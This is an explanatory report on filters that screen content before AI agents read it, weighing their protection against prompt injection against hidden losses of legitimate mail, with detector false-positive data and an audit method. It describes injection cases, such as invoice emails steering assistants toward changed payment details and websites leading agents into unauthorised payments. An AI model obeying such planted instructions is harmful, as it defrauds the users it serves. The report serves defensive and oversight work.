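# Upstream filters on AI agents and what they cost oversight

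## How a filter in front of an AI agent works, and who sees what

An upstream filter is any component that removes, alters or holds back content before an AI agent reads it. Companies install these filters mainly to keep out prompt injection, which is text that someone places in an email, web page or document to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The filters also catch harmless text. When a filter removes a harmless message and leaves no sign, the agent carries on without it, and neither its user nor anyone who later checks its work has an obvious reason to look for missing content.

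### Agents, tools and context

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email search, a web browser or a database query. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. A developer's software sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software, not the model, runs the tool and sends back the result, called the tool output, along with everything that came before. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The context is all the text the model has when it picks its next step, so an email that enters the context at the second step can still influence the tenth.

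The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the code in between, so it can't see a filter in that code. The format of the reply doesn't reveal a filter either. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a reply has an optional content field and an optional error flag, a status field that shows whether the call succeeded. A filter can therefore empty a reply and leave the error flag unset, and the model receives what a tool with nothing to report might have sent.

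Outsiders' text can redirect an agent because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an old weakness in databases. A database can treat a customer's entry strictly as data, but a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, the model receives the request and the CV as one stretch of text, so a sentence in the CV that asks for approval may affect the model much as the recruiter's own words do. Developers can train models to give the user's instructions priority, or they can mark outside text as data. David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it,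 and thinks nobody may ever fix the vulnerability completely.

### Kinds of filter, and the case for them

A detector is a classifier that scores content for prompt injection and flags anything above a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector screens every tool output before it enters the agent's context. If it flags one, the software either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. A sanitizer cuts suspected instructions out of a text and passes on the rest. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses an ordinary language model for this, prompted to find and remove the injected text. Quarantine means holding a flagged item where its intended reader cannot see it but someone else can release it.

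All of these filters sometimes flag legitimate items (false positives) and let injected items through (false negatives). Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

The security argument for filtering is correct as far as it goes: an agent cannot obey malicious text it never reads. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) relays a case from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email carried text meant for the recipient's AI assistant. The text was meant to make the assistant list a change of vendor payment details as a priority, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Mascellino gives no figures on how many such emails were sent or succeeded. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident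 monitor, records two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments, with financial losses.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a design that removes injected text before the agent reads it and also blocks harmful payments. Blocking the payment alone would protect the user's money, but according to the paper, a model that has read an injection keeps working for the attacker and neglects the user's task.

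Liu calls a detector the easiest defence to deploy because it needs no change to the agent or the model. A company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot retrain it, but it can put a classifier in front of it. On benchmarks, at least, a filter need not make the agent much less useful. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) compares its proposed sanitizer with other defences, and the sanitizer came closest to stopping every attack with no loss of usefulness.

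It is harder to say how much protection a filter adds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Determined attackers lower detection rates further. But most injections fail even when they reach the model. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) analysed about 460,000 attempts from a public challenge to attack an email assistant. Defences detected about half of them after the assistant had retrieved the email. Nearly all the rest got past the defences but led to no tool call, and only 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. Still, sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, and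 one success may result in a payment. David C advises relying more on fixed limits to what the system can do than on keeping bad content out. Liu likewise treats a detector as something to combine with such limits.

### The supplier's message

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent for purchasing. Each morning a buyer, the agent's user, asks it to read the supplier mail, update the orders and send any replies needed. A genuine supplier has set parts aside for the company and writes, "Please confirm by Friday or we release the stock." The detector flags the sentence because it reads like an instruction, with a request, a deadline and a consequence, and the software removes it. No confirmation goes out, and the following week the supplier sells the parts to someone else.

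The example is invented, but the mistake is familiar. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace it to developers' usual definition of the problem, under which detectors typically treat any text that contains an instruction as malicious. In their example, a writing assistant's grammar tool returns the advice to use the active voice, which is an instruction but also what the user needs. They therefore train a classifier to distinguish three kinds of text: instructions that try to override the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instruction. The supplier's request fits the buyer's task, but a detector that scores the email without seeing the buyer's request has little information to tell that it does.

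Some filters would remove the supplier's wording by design. The sanitizer prompt in *VIGIL* (2026) lists "Please", "You should" and "Make sure to" among the phrases to delete, along with verbs of obligation. This rule makes sense for the tool descriptions it was written for, which don't need to ask for anything, but business mail consists largely of requests. *SPILLWAY* has a rule more relevant to purchasing, which replaces any claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account. That rule would stop the fraud that Barracuda described, but it would also block a genuine notice from a supplier that had changed banks.

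Developers can reduce such errors. Hashmi and colleagues found that training a detector on harmless emails that resemble attacks reduced its false alarms, and it still detected real attacks. But detectors can also flag harmless text that doesn't resemble an attack. One detector that Liu tested gave its maximum score to a banking tool's confirmation that read, in full, "Password updated." The fifteen detectors in that study flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool outputs.

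### From the sender to the context

The supplier's email passes through several systems before any model reads it. It first reaches the company's mail gateway, the server that checks incoming mail for spam, fraud and malware. Mail systems such as Microsoft's also have their own controls at this stage and can quarantine a message before it reaches anyone's inbox. If the gateway accepts the email, it goes to the mailbox, where the buyer could open it. The agent then calls its mail tool, which searches the mailbox and returns what it finds as a tool output. The detector scores that output, and the text enters the context only if the score stays below the threshold.

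In the example, the email gets no further than the detector. The buyer could still read the original in the mailbox, but uses an agent to avoid reading all the supplier mail.

The amount removed depends on the filter. A detector of the kind Liu describes acts on whole tool outputs, so if the mail tool returns ten emails in one output, the agent can lose all ten because of one flagged sentence. A sanitizer removes less, though sometimes more than the suspicious sentence. When *SPILLWAY* finds a clause addressed to the agent, it keeps what came before, such as an order number in the first line, and removes everything from that clause to the end of the output, including any order number under the signature.

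The table shows who could find out that the supplier's email existed. It assumes that the filter sits between the mail tool and the agent's context, and the mailbox keeps the original. The administrator runs the mail system and the filter. The auditor is anyone inside or outside the company who later checks what the agent did and why.

| | No filter | Silent removal | Removal with notice | Delivery with a warning |
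|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | Knows the email went out; a reply shows that it arrived | Knows the email went out; cannot tell removal from neglect | As with silent removal, unless a notice also goes to the sender | As with no filter |
| **User** | Yes, from the agent's report or the mailbox | Only by opening the mailbox, with no cue to do so | Yes, if the notice reaches the user or the agent passes it on | Yes, from the agent's report or the mailbox |
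| **Agent** | Yes, the full text is in the context | No | The context shows that something is missing, without the text | Yes, the full text and the warning are in the context |
| **Administrator** | Yes, from the mail system | Yes, from the mail system; the removal shows only if the filter keeps a log | Yes, from the mail system; the notice points to the removal | Yes, from the mail system |
| **Auditor** | Yes, from the agent's record | Not from the agent's record; only from the mailbox or a filter log | The agent's record shows a removal; the text must come from elsewhere | Yes, from the agent's record, with the warning |

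Under silent removal, the administrator and the auditor can still find the email, but only by comparing the agent's record with the mailbox or a filter log, and nobody does that without a reason. The supplier, the only person certain that the email existed, cannot see any of those records. If the gateway had quarantined the email instead, the buyer would be worse off too, because the email would not be in the mailbox.

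### Content, removal and reason

A "silent" filter may hide the content of a message, the fact that it removed something, its reason for doing so, or any combination of these. *No More, No Less* (2026) reproduces a sanitizer prompt that requires the model to return separately the cleaned text, a true-or-false verdict on whether the original was safe, and a brief explanation of what it removed and why. A developer can then, for example, give the agent the cleaned text and the verdict and keep the explanation in a log for the administrator.

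*CausalArmor* (2026) prompts its sanitizer model to return only the cleaned text, without any explanation. An agent behind that sanitizer would get the supplier's greeting and perhaps the order number, with no mark where the request had been. If the software kept a copy of the original, an auditor could compare the two versions and see what was removed, but couldn't recover the reason because the model never wrote one down.

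Pydantic, which makes a widely used toolkit for building agents in Python, offers a component that can replace a high-risk tool result with a "blocked" message. The agent then sees that something was removed, but not what it was. According to Pydantic's documentation, rejecting a result also drops the original value, content and metadata. This may not matter much for an email, because the mailbox has another copy, but a web page may have changed by the time anyone looks for the original.

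A filter that delivers suspicious content with a warning hides nothing from the agent. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic scans tool outputs before they enter the context. If an output looks like an attempt to take over the agent's behaviour, the software adds a warning and passes the output along. The supplier's request would reach the agent, but so would a real injection. This approach therefore gives up the strongest argument for filtering and depends on how the agent reacts to the warning.

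A filter can also change a message without leaving a gap. *AttriGuard* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to rewrite commands as neutral description while keeping every name, number and date. If a filter applied this prompt to the supplier's email, the agent might read that the text mentions confirmation by Friday and a release of stock. An auditor who searched the agent's record for the deadline would find it, and might well conclude that the agent had received the request and ignored it.

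## Finding every place where content is removed

In the supplier email example, the detector in front of the agent removed the request. Several other systems could have done the same, and the company bought most of them for other purposes. A spam filter or a rule the buyer once wrote to tidy the inbox can keep a message from the agent, but neither would appear on a list of AI security products.

A reviewer can find where content is removed by taking one source that the agent reads, such as supplier mail, and listing every system that handles a message between the sender and the agent's context. The reviewer then asks whoever runs each system what it can delete, change, hold or leave out, and whether anyone chose that setting or it was the default. The list should also record where removed items go, how long they stay there, who is notified and who can release them. Web pages and shared files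 take other routes, so each needs its own list.

Two mailboxes in the same company can also have different filters. As Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* points out, Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can read any shared mailbox its user can access. That mailbox may not have the same licence, and therefore the same protection, as the user's own.

### From the gateway to the mailbox

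A mail gateway usually runs several filters that treat the sender differently. Under Microsoft's default settings, one rejects emails with certain attachment types and returns a non-delivery report, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* on quarantine. A supplier who received that report would know to try again.

Other gateway filters hold the message instead. Microsoft's *MC1440701*, a notice to administrators, announces an optional setting, due in August 2026, that quarantines emails with password-protected attachments the scanner cannot check. The setting is meant to stop malware, but if a supplier puts a password on its price list, the whole email could be quarantined, including an unrelated request in the body.

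Administrators can also write their own rules for mail in transit, which Microsoft calls mail flow rules. When one of these rules quarantines a message, the recipient isn't notified. A rule can easily remain active after the employee who wrote it leaves, so the list of filters should come from the system's current settings rather than from memory.

If the company runs another vendor's filter alongside Microsoft's, Microsoft warns that the second filter can quarantine a message again after an administrator releases it from quarantine, remove some of its content or stop it from arriving. An administrator who sees the status "Released" therefore still needs to run a message trace, a search of the delivery records, to confirm that the message reached the inbox.

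Mail that passes the gateway can still end up somewhere the agent doesn't look. By default, Microsoft's system delivers spam to the Junk Email folder, where the buyer can find it. Under the "Strict" preset security settings, it quarantines spam instead. Inbox rules can also move or delete messages after they arrive. A rule that sorts supplier mail into its own folder is harmless to a buyer who knows the folder, but an agent whose tool searches only the inbox will miss everything in that folder.

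### From the mailbox to the model

A program that reads a mailbox may receive fewer messages than the mailbox's owner can see. Google's *Method: users.messages.list*, the reference page for the call that lists Gmail messages, describes an optional switch, `includeSpamTrash`, that adds spam and trash to the results. The page doesn't state the default, but de Mello, an engineering manager who wrote a guide for the mail software company Nylas, says it is `false`. The call therefore leaves out spam and trash unless the program turns the switch on.

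A connector built on Gmail can inherit this behaviour. According to Nylas' *Why does the search endpoint not return all messages for Google?*, the Nylas search endpoint misses messages in the trash unless the query includes `in:anywhere`. A developer who uses such a connector may never have read Google's page.

Leaving out spam is a sensible default because spam folders are likely to contain attacks, but it also makes the spam filter's mistakes harder to notice. If the filter wrongly marks the supplier's email as spam, the agent may report that the supplier hasn't written, even though the buyer could find the email in the spam folder.

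The same Gmail call returns at most 100 messages by default, and the program can raise that limit to 500. It also returns a token for fetching the next page. If the tool doesn't use that token, the agent never sees the messages after the first page, just as it wouldn't if a filter had removed them as harmful.

Companies normally use data-loss prevention rules to stop sensitive information from leaving, but these rules can also limit what an assistant reads. Microsoft describes a preview feature in which Copilot skips external web search and answers from the company's own data if the user's prompt contains sensitive information, such as a credit card number. A buyer who pasted a card number into a question about current prices would get an answer that didn't use any web pages.

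Some assistants search an index, a searchable copy of the company's text, instead of the mailbox itself. Office 365 IT Pros explains that Microsoft Search indexes the text of emails and makes it available to Copilot. The administrator should find out which folders and file types any such index covers and how soon new messages appear in it. Search systems also usually return only the top-ranked results, so the agent may never receive a message that is in the index.

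The tool-output detector may belong to a different department from the agent. Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, can inspect the prompts, tool calls and tool responses of agents that run on an employee's computer, such as coding assistants. Microsoft says Defender can either record or block what it finds, and that it notifies the user when it blocks something. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a summary of new features published in November, lists an extension of this protection on Windows. An agent's developer may not know that the security team has turned the protection on, so both need to contribute to the list.

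The last place to check is outside the company, at the model provider, which may run its own classifiers on the text that customers send. Microsoft (2025) includes a detector called Prompt Shields among its defences against injected instructions, and Anthropic's scanner in Claude Code is another example. A customer usually can't inspect such a classifier, but can ask the provider whether the classifier drops or changes text, refuses the whole request or only adds a warning, and whether the reply includes a status field showing which of these happened.

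### Three Microsoft controls

Microsoft has three controls that can keep email from Copilot, and a mistake by each one is visible to different people.

The first filter works at the gateway. Defender for Office 365, which filters incoming mail, gained prompt injection protection as a public preview in July 2026. The 2 September update to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) moved the planned general release from early September to early October. The protection is on by default for companies with Defender's Plan 2 licence or the Microsoft 365 E5 package. Microsoft tells them that they don't need to do anything, so a company can get this filter without anyone there deciding to install it.

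O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a language model to examine an email's subject, body, any hidden text and any quoted or forwarded messages. Defender combines the result with its other evidence about the email. It could therefore quarantine a supplier's reply because of a sentence someone else wrote earlier in the thread.

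Defender classifies a hit as "high confidence phishing", which determines who can see the email afterwards. By default, recipients can view, release or delete quarantined spam and ordinary phishing, but only administrators can act on high confidence phishing. According to Microsoft's guide for recipients, recipients can't even see these messages.

The recipient gets no notification either, because the default policy for this category has notifications turned off. An administrator can turn them on with a custom policy. The recipient then receives the sender, subject and date of each quarantined message but, according to Microsoft, can still only request its release. The custom policy has no effect on users in the Standard or Strict preset, because those settings take priority. Administrators can schedule notifications every four hours, daily or weekly. With a weekly schedule, the supplier's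 Friday deadline could pass before the buyer learned that the email existed.

Quarantined messages also expire, after which nobody can recover them. The default retention period is 15 days, according to O365Reports, but administrators can change it in their anti-spam policies, so the list should contain the company's actual setting.

To correct a mistake, administrators can search for emails that Defender has marked "Prompt Injection Protection", release a legitimate one, report the error to Microsoft and make an exception for the future. But an administrator is unlikely to know that the buyer expects a message from this supplier, and the buyer, who does know, cannot see the quarantine entry.

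The second control is a data-loss rule in Purview, Microsoft's suite for managing company data. It stops Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation but leaves the email in the mailbox. According to Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), the rule doesn't change delivery, retention or the user's access to mail. It is off by default and has been in public preview since June 2026. In November, Microsoft postponed general release to June 2027.

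Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* reports a test of a DLP rule. With the rule on, an email from Google about "Google Payments" stayed in the inbox, but Copilot reported finding no such email.

This rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's registered domains and treats any other domain as external, without assessing whether the message is dangerous. A sister company with a separate Microsoft 365 account may therefore count as external too. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent ran on Copilot, the rule would hide all of its supplier mail, including messages that arrived before the rule took effect, so the agent could answer the same question differently afterwards.

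The company might want to limit the rule to likely targets of attack, such as executives. Office 365 IT Pros suggests doing this with an administrative unit, which is a defined group of accounts, but Microsoft's documentation for Copilot data-loss policies lists administrative units as unsupported. An administrator who tries it should test the rule on one account inside the group and one outside.

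The third control, already generally available, is a Purview rule for items with a sensitivity label such as "Confidential". Copilot doesn't read the content of an item whose label the rule covers, but the item can still appear in the citations under Copilot's answer. If a colleague forwarded the supplier's email with such a label, the buyer might see it cited and open it.

A citation is better than no mention of the source, but it can also mislead, because readers normally assume that the answer draws on the cited item. Here Copilot might cite the email without having read the deadline in it, and the buyer might assume that the answer accounts for the email.

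The rule also has gaps that affect any list of what it removes. It covers emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 but not calendar invitations, and policy changes can take up to four hours to apply.

The table compares the three controls under their default settings, once an administrator has turned on the two Purview rules.

| | Defender prompt injection protection | Purview rule for external email | Purview rule for labelled items |
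|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the content stays** | In quarantine, until it expires | In the user's mailbox | In the mailbox or the company's file store |
| **What Copilot can use** | Nothing from the email | Nothing from the email | Not the content, though the answer may cite the item |
| **What the user can see** | No email and no notification | The email, but no sign in Copilot's answer that it exists | Possibly a citation, and the item itself |
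| **Who could notice a mistake** | An administrator who reviews the quarantine, or a sender who follows up | A user who compares the mailbox with Copilot's answer | A user who opens the cited item |

Defender leaves the most people unaware, since neither the user nor Copilot sees any sign of the email it removes. But it removes far fewer messages than the external-email rule, which hides all email from outside the company. A company might reasonably prefer either one, but it should know which it has. It can tell its staff in one sentence what Copilot cannot read under the external-email rule, but it has no equally simple way to describe what a classifier will flag.

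### Why a count of catches says little about mistakes

In November, Touil (2026) reported in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* that, according to Microsoft, Defender caught almost 10,000 attempts at prompt injection by email in four weeks. The number suggests that attackers are using the method, and it may help a company decide whether it needs a filter, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate emails the filter removed.

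A filter's count of catches normally includes everything it flagged, right or wrong. A filter that flags and removes 10,000 emails as injections would report the same total whether 100 or 4,000 of them were legitimate. Lowering its threshold would raise the total even if attackers sent nothing new, so a rising count may mean more attacks or more mistakes.

An absence of complaints doesn't show that a filter removed only harmful emails. Recipients can't see emails quarantined as high confidence phishing and by default aren't notified about them, so they are unlikely to report that one was legitimate. Someone with access has to read a random sample of the flagged emails and decide which were harmless. Finding the attacks that the filter missed would take a separate sample of delivered mail.

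### A test with 20 messages

A list based on settings and interviews may be incomplete. Administrators can check it by sending 20 harmless messages from outside the company and tracking how far each one gets.

Each message needs a distinctive label, such as an invented product name and a number, in both the subject and the body. The messages should otherwise resemble the agent's normal mail. For the purchasing agent, they might include plain delivery notices, requests with a deadline, a forwarded thread and an email with a password-protected attachment. None should contain a real or imitation attack, because the test is about what happens to legitimate mail.

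The sender should use an ordinary outside account with no exemption from the company's filters. Twenty similar emails within a minute could look like spam, so it is better to spread them over several days. The sender also keeps a record of any that bounce.

Someone should restrict the agent to drafting replies before it reads the test messages, or it may confirm orders for products that don't exist. The buyer then gives the agent the usual request to read the supplier mail. Asking for the test messages by name would be a different test, since a search for an unusual word may find an email that the agent's normal search leaves out.

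An administrator now looks for each message at every station. The message trace and the quarantine cover the gateway, and a search of all folders covers the mailbox. For the later stations, the software has to save the mail tool's output both before and after the detector scores it. If it normally saves only what enters the context, a developer can add a temporary log for the test. These numbers are invented:

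| Station | Messages left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sent from outside | 20 | |
| Past the gateway | 18 | Two are in quarantine |
| In the inbox | 16 | One is in Junk Email, and an inbox rule moved another |
| In the mail tool's output | 15 | The search index did not contain one |
| In the text sent to the model | 12 | The detector flagged three |
| In the agent's answer | 11 | One has no known cause |

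The buyer could find 18 of these messages by searching every folder, but the agent reported only 11. A test of the detector alone would have found three of the nine losses. It would have started with the 15 messages that reached the detector and missed the five that disappeared earlier.

The company sent the last missing message to the provider, so either the model left it out of the answer or one of the provider's classifiers removed it. Repeating the request a few times may help show which happened. If the agent mentions the message on some runs, the model probably omitted it the first time. If it never does, the company should ask the provider.

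The whole test is worth repeating after a change to any station, including changes a software supplier makes by default, as Microsoft did with Defender. After changing a Purview rule for Copilot, the administrator should wait at least four hours before testing again. In the second run, the administrator should also ask about the messages from the first, because a new rule can hide old mail.

Twenty messages are enough to detect a station that removes a large share of messages, but too few to measure how often a station removes messages by mistake. A station that mistakenly removes one message in 20 on average would still let all 20 through about 36% of the time.

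## Measuring how often legitimate content is blocked

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Measuring it takes hundreds or thousands of items known to be harmless, and harmlessness is hard to establish for live mail. Liu got enough of these items from two public benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks for comparing agents. The study gives error rates for fifteen detectors on the kind of text that an agent's tools return.

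### Replaying tasks that contain no attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can finish their work when attackers plant instructions in what they read. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Every task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, with as many as 18 calls.

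The other benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct result. It also lists the right tool calls for each task.

Liu ran these calls directly, without a language model, and collected 339 tool outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. The data contained no attacks, so any flag was a false positive, and nobody had to read the outputs to decide. Replaying fixed calls also removes the agent's own variation, which can be large. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that even leading agents succeeded in all of eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of τ-bench's retail tasks.

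To measure detection, Liu put known attacks into the same data, repeated the calls and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt had searched each output for the attack's exact wording, but AgentDojo's software had changed the line breaks, so the search missed every output containing one common attack. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms. Anyone who labels a test set by searching for known phrases can make the same mistake.

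### What the fifteen detectors flagged

The table shows percentages, and all columns except the last use each detector's default threshold. "Ordinary text" means about 7,500 harmless passages from software README files, business emails and educational web pages. The "tasks" columns give the task block rate, the share of tasks in which the detector flagged at least one legitimate output. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo injections that each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate outputs.

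| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks | AgentDojo injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon-Labs** | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 82.2 |
| **Prompt Guard 2 (22M)** | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 |
| **Prompt Guard 2 (86M)** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| **Wolf Defender** | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.8 |
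| **Qualifire Sentinel** | 18.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| **Sentinel v2** | 17.2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| **TestSavant-L** | 3.8 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 27.8 |
| **ProtectAI v1** | 0.3 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| **Prismor-1.5B** | 57.7 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| **Sheltron** | 12.0 | 10.6 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 20.1 |
| **ProtectAI v2-small** | 1.6 | 12.1 | 34.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
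| **PIGuard** | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| **ProtectAI v2** | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 80.3 | 0.5 |
| **Prompt Guard 1** | 5.8 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| **JasperLS** | 99.9 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 99.6 | 23.4 |

The detector PIGuard gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated" in a task where the user had asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. If the software stops the agent at the first flag, the bill goes unpaid. Liu calls this example typical because the flagged outputs contained no instructions.

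A test on ordinary prose wouldn't have predicted these errors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A company that tested it on old emails would expect to lose about one item in 80, but might lose nearly one in three once the filter was screening an agent's tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of the ordinary text and almost none of the tool outputs. The manufacturer couldn't predict the error rate for its purchasing agent's mail from either column alone, because the mail tool returns prose wrapped in data fields.

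Some false positives come from how data is formatted or labeled. AgentDojo returns its data as YAML, which puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names from a larger set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still detected about the same share of attacks. Sheltron accepts a label that states where a text came from. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's outputs when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% when they were correctly labeled as tool results.

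Better formatting doesn't make a poor detector accurate, though. With the field names gone and the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections. It caught 95.1% at the same false-positive rate on BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code, but its developers had trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. A buyer who sees a high detection score should ask what the developer trained the detector on.

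Four detectors raised almost no false alarms on either set of tool outputs and still caught more than half of the injections in each benchmark: Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The zeros in the table are somewhat uncertain, however. A detector that flags 0.9% of outputs on average would flag none of 339 about one time in twenty, and one that flags 0.2% would flag none of 1,533 about as often. Both figures assume the outputs are independent, which is doubtful for τ-bench. Its shop has only 50 products, according to *CAST* (2026), so many outputs probably repeat the same records.

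Liu found that a detector's false-positive ranking on one agent benchmark was a fair guide to its ranking on the other, with roughly five in six pairs of detectors in the same order on both. A detector's false-positive rate can still differ greatly between the two, as Prismor's 6.5% and 46.2% show. Detection rankings agreed much less. Both benchmarks are simulations, and the study covers only detectors that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence, so a company that rents a commercial detector has to measure it itself.

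In the supplier example, the detector scored the email without the buyer's request. Liu tested whether including the request helps. Sheltron has an input for the user's request, but using it made the false alarms worse. On AgentDojo the detector then flagged 26.0% of legitimate outputs instead of 10.6%, and on τ-bench it flagged 69.7% instead of 4.4%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its training may not have covered it. Liu also gave two small general-purpose language models the user's request and one tool output at a time, and instructed them not to flag ordinary requests between people, which is what most supplier mail contains. They flagged about 5% of τ-bench's legitimate outputs, and 1.4% and 4.8% of BIPIA's harmless texts. On both agent benchmarks, they caught fewer injections than the best detector.

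Other studies found causes of false alarms that matter more for supplier mail. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combination of defences interfered with 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts, mostly because the texts contained language that resembled instructions. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for several detectors on long documents, so long email threads may need separate testing. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, may also suit a company whose mail is largely requests, since *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as including helpful instructions from third parties.

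### From blocked outputs to blocked tasks

A task can fail because of a single missing output, so longer tasks are at greater risk. Suppose that a detector flags each legitimate output with probability p. It passes one output with probability 1 − p and, if its mistakes are independent, passes all n outputs in a task with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it flags at least one is therefore:

task block rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

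AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks, an average of 3.5 per task. For ProtectAI v2, p is 0.301, so the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks lose at least one output. The observed figure was 69.1%.

For PIGuard, p is 0.295 and the prediction is again about 71%, but the observed figure was 59.8%. The percentages imply that ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs in 67 tasks, and PIGuard flagged 100 outputs in 58 tasks. PIGuard made almost as many mistakes, but more of them fell in the same tasks. This overlap is clearer for Prompt Guard 1, which flagged more outputs than either, 108, in only 52 tasks, where the formula predicts about 72 tasks.

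Tasks also differ in length, and using their average length makes the formula's prediction slightly too high. That can't explain the differences between these detectors, because all of them screened the same tasks. Chance may explain some of the gap between ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, since Liu's 95% intervals for them overlap (60–78% and 51–70%).

False alarms may cluster because a detector reacts to the format of one tool. The flags then fall only on tasks that call this tool, with several flags on tasks that call it several times. Clustering reduces the number of blocked tasks, but the same users may lose content repeatedly. If a detector wrongly flags delivery notices because of their layout, the employee who handles deliveries has a nearly useless agent, even though the company's average looks acceptable. The formula is useful for a first estimate, but counting blocked tasks for each kind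 of work is better.

The formula shows why a false-positive rate that seems low can be too high for an agent. At a rate of 1%, a task with 3.5 outputs has a 3.5% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked. With 18 outputs, the chance is 17%, and with 50 it is about 40%. To block no more than 1% of its legitimate 20-output tasks, a company needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. At the 5.7% rate in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, a task that retrieves five texts has a 25% chance of at least one false positive. The paper calls its loss of performance acceptable for most applications, but it measured this on question-answering tests, not on long tasks with tools.

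A blocked task fails if the software stops the agent at any flag. If the software only drops the flagged output, the agent may still finish, for example when the missing text merely confirmed a password change that had already happened. On the other hand, a real agent often makes more calls than the listed solution, so the detector has more chances to make a mistake.

The most direct way to measure wrongful blocking is to run the agent on harmless tasks with and without the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and a ProtectAI detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything. They concluded that the detector had too many false positives and significantly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Several other defences in the same experiment increased that number.

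### Why most alarms can be false

A false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a filter flags. The share of flagged items that are legitimate also depends on how common attacks are, so it can't be worked out from the false-positive rate alone.

Suppose a detector catches 82.2% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, and screens 100,000 tool outputs, 100 of which contain an injection. It will catch about 82 of the injections and miss about 18. It will also raise about 999 false alarms on the 99,900 legitimate outputs, so about 7.6% of its alarms will be correct.

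The assumed share of attacks makes a large difference:

| Share of outputs with an injection | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 822 | 990 | 45% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 82 | 999 | 7.6% |
| **1 in 100,000** | About 1 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

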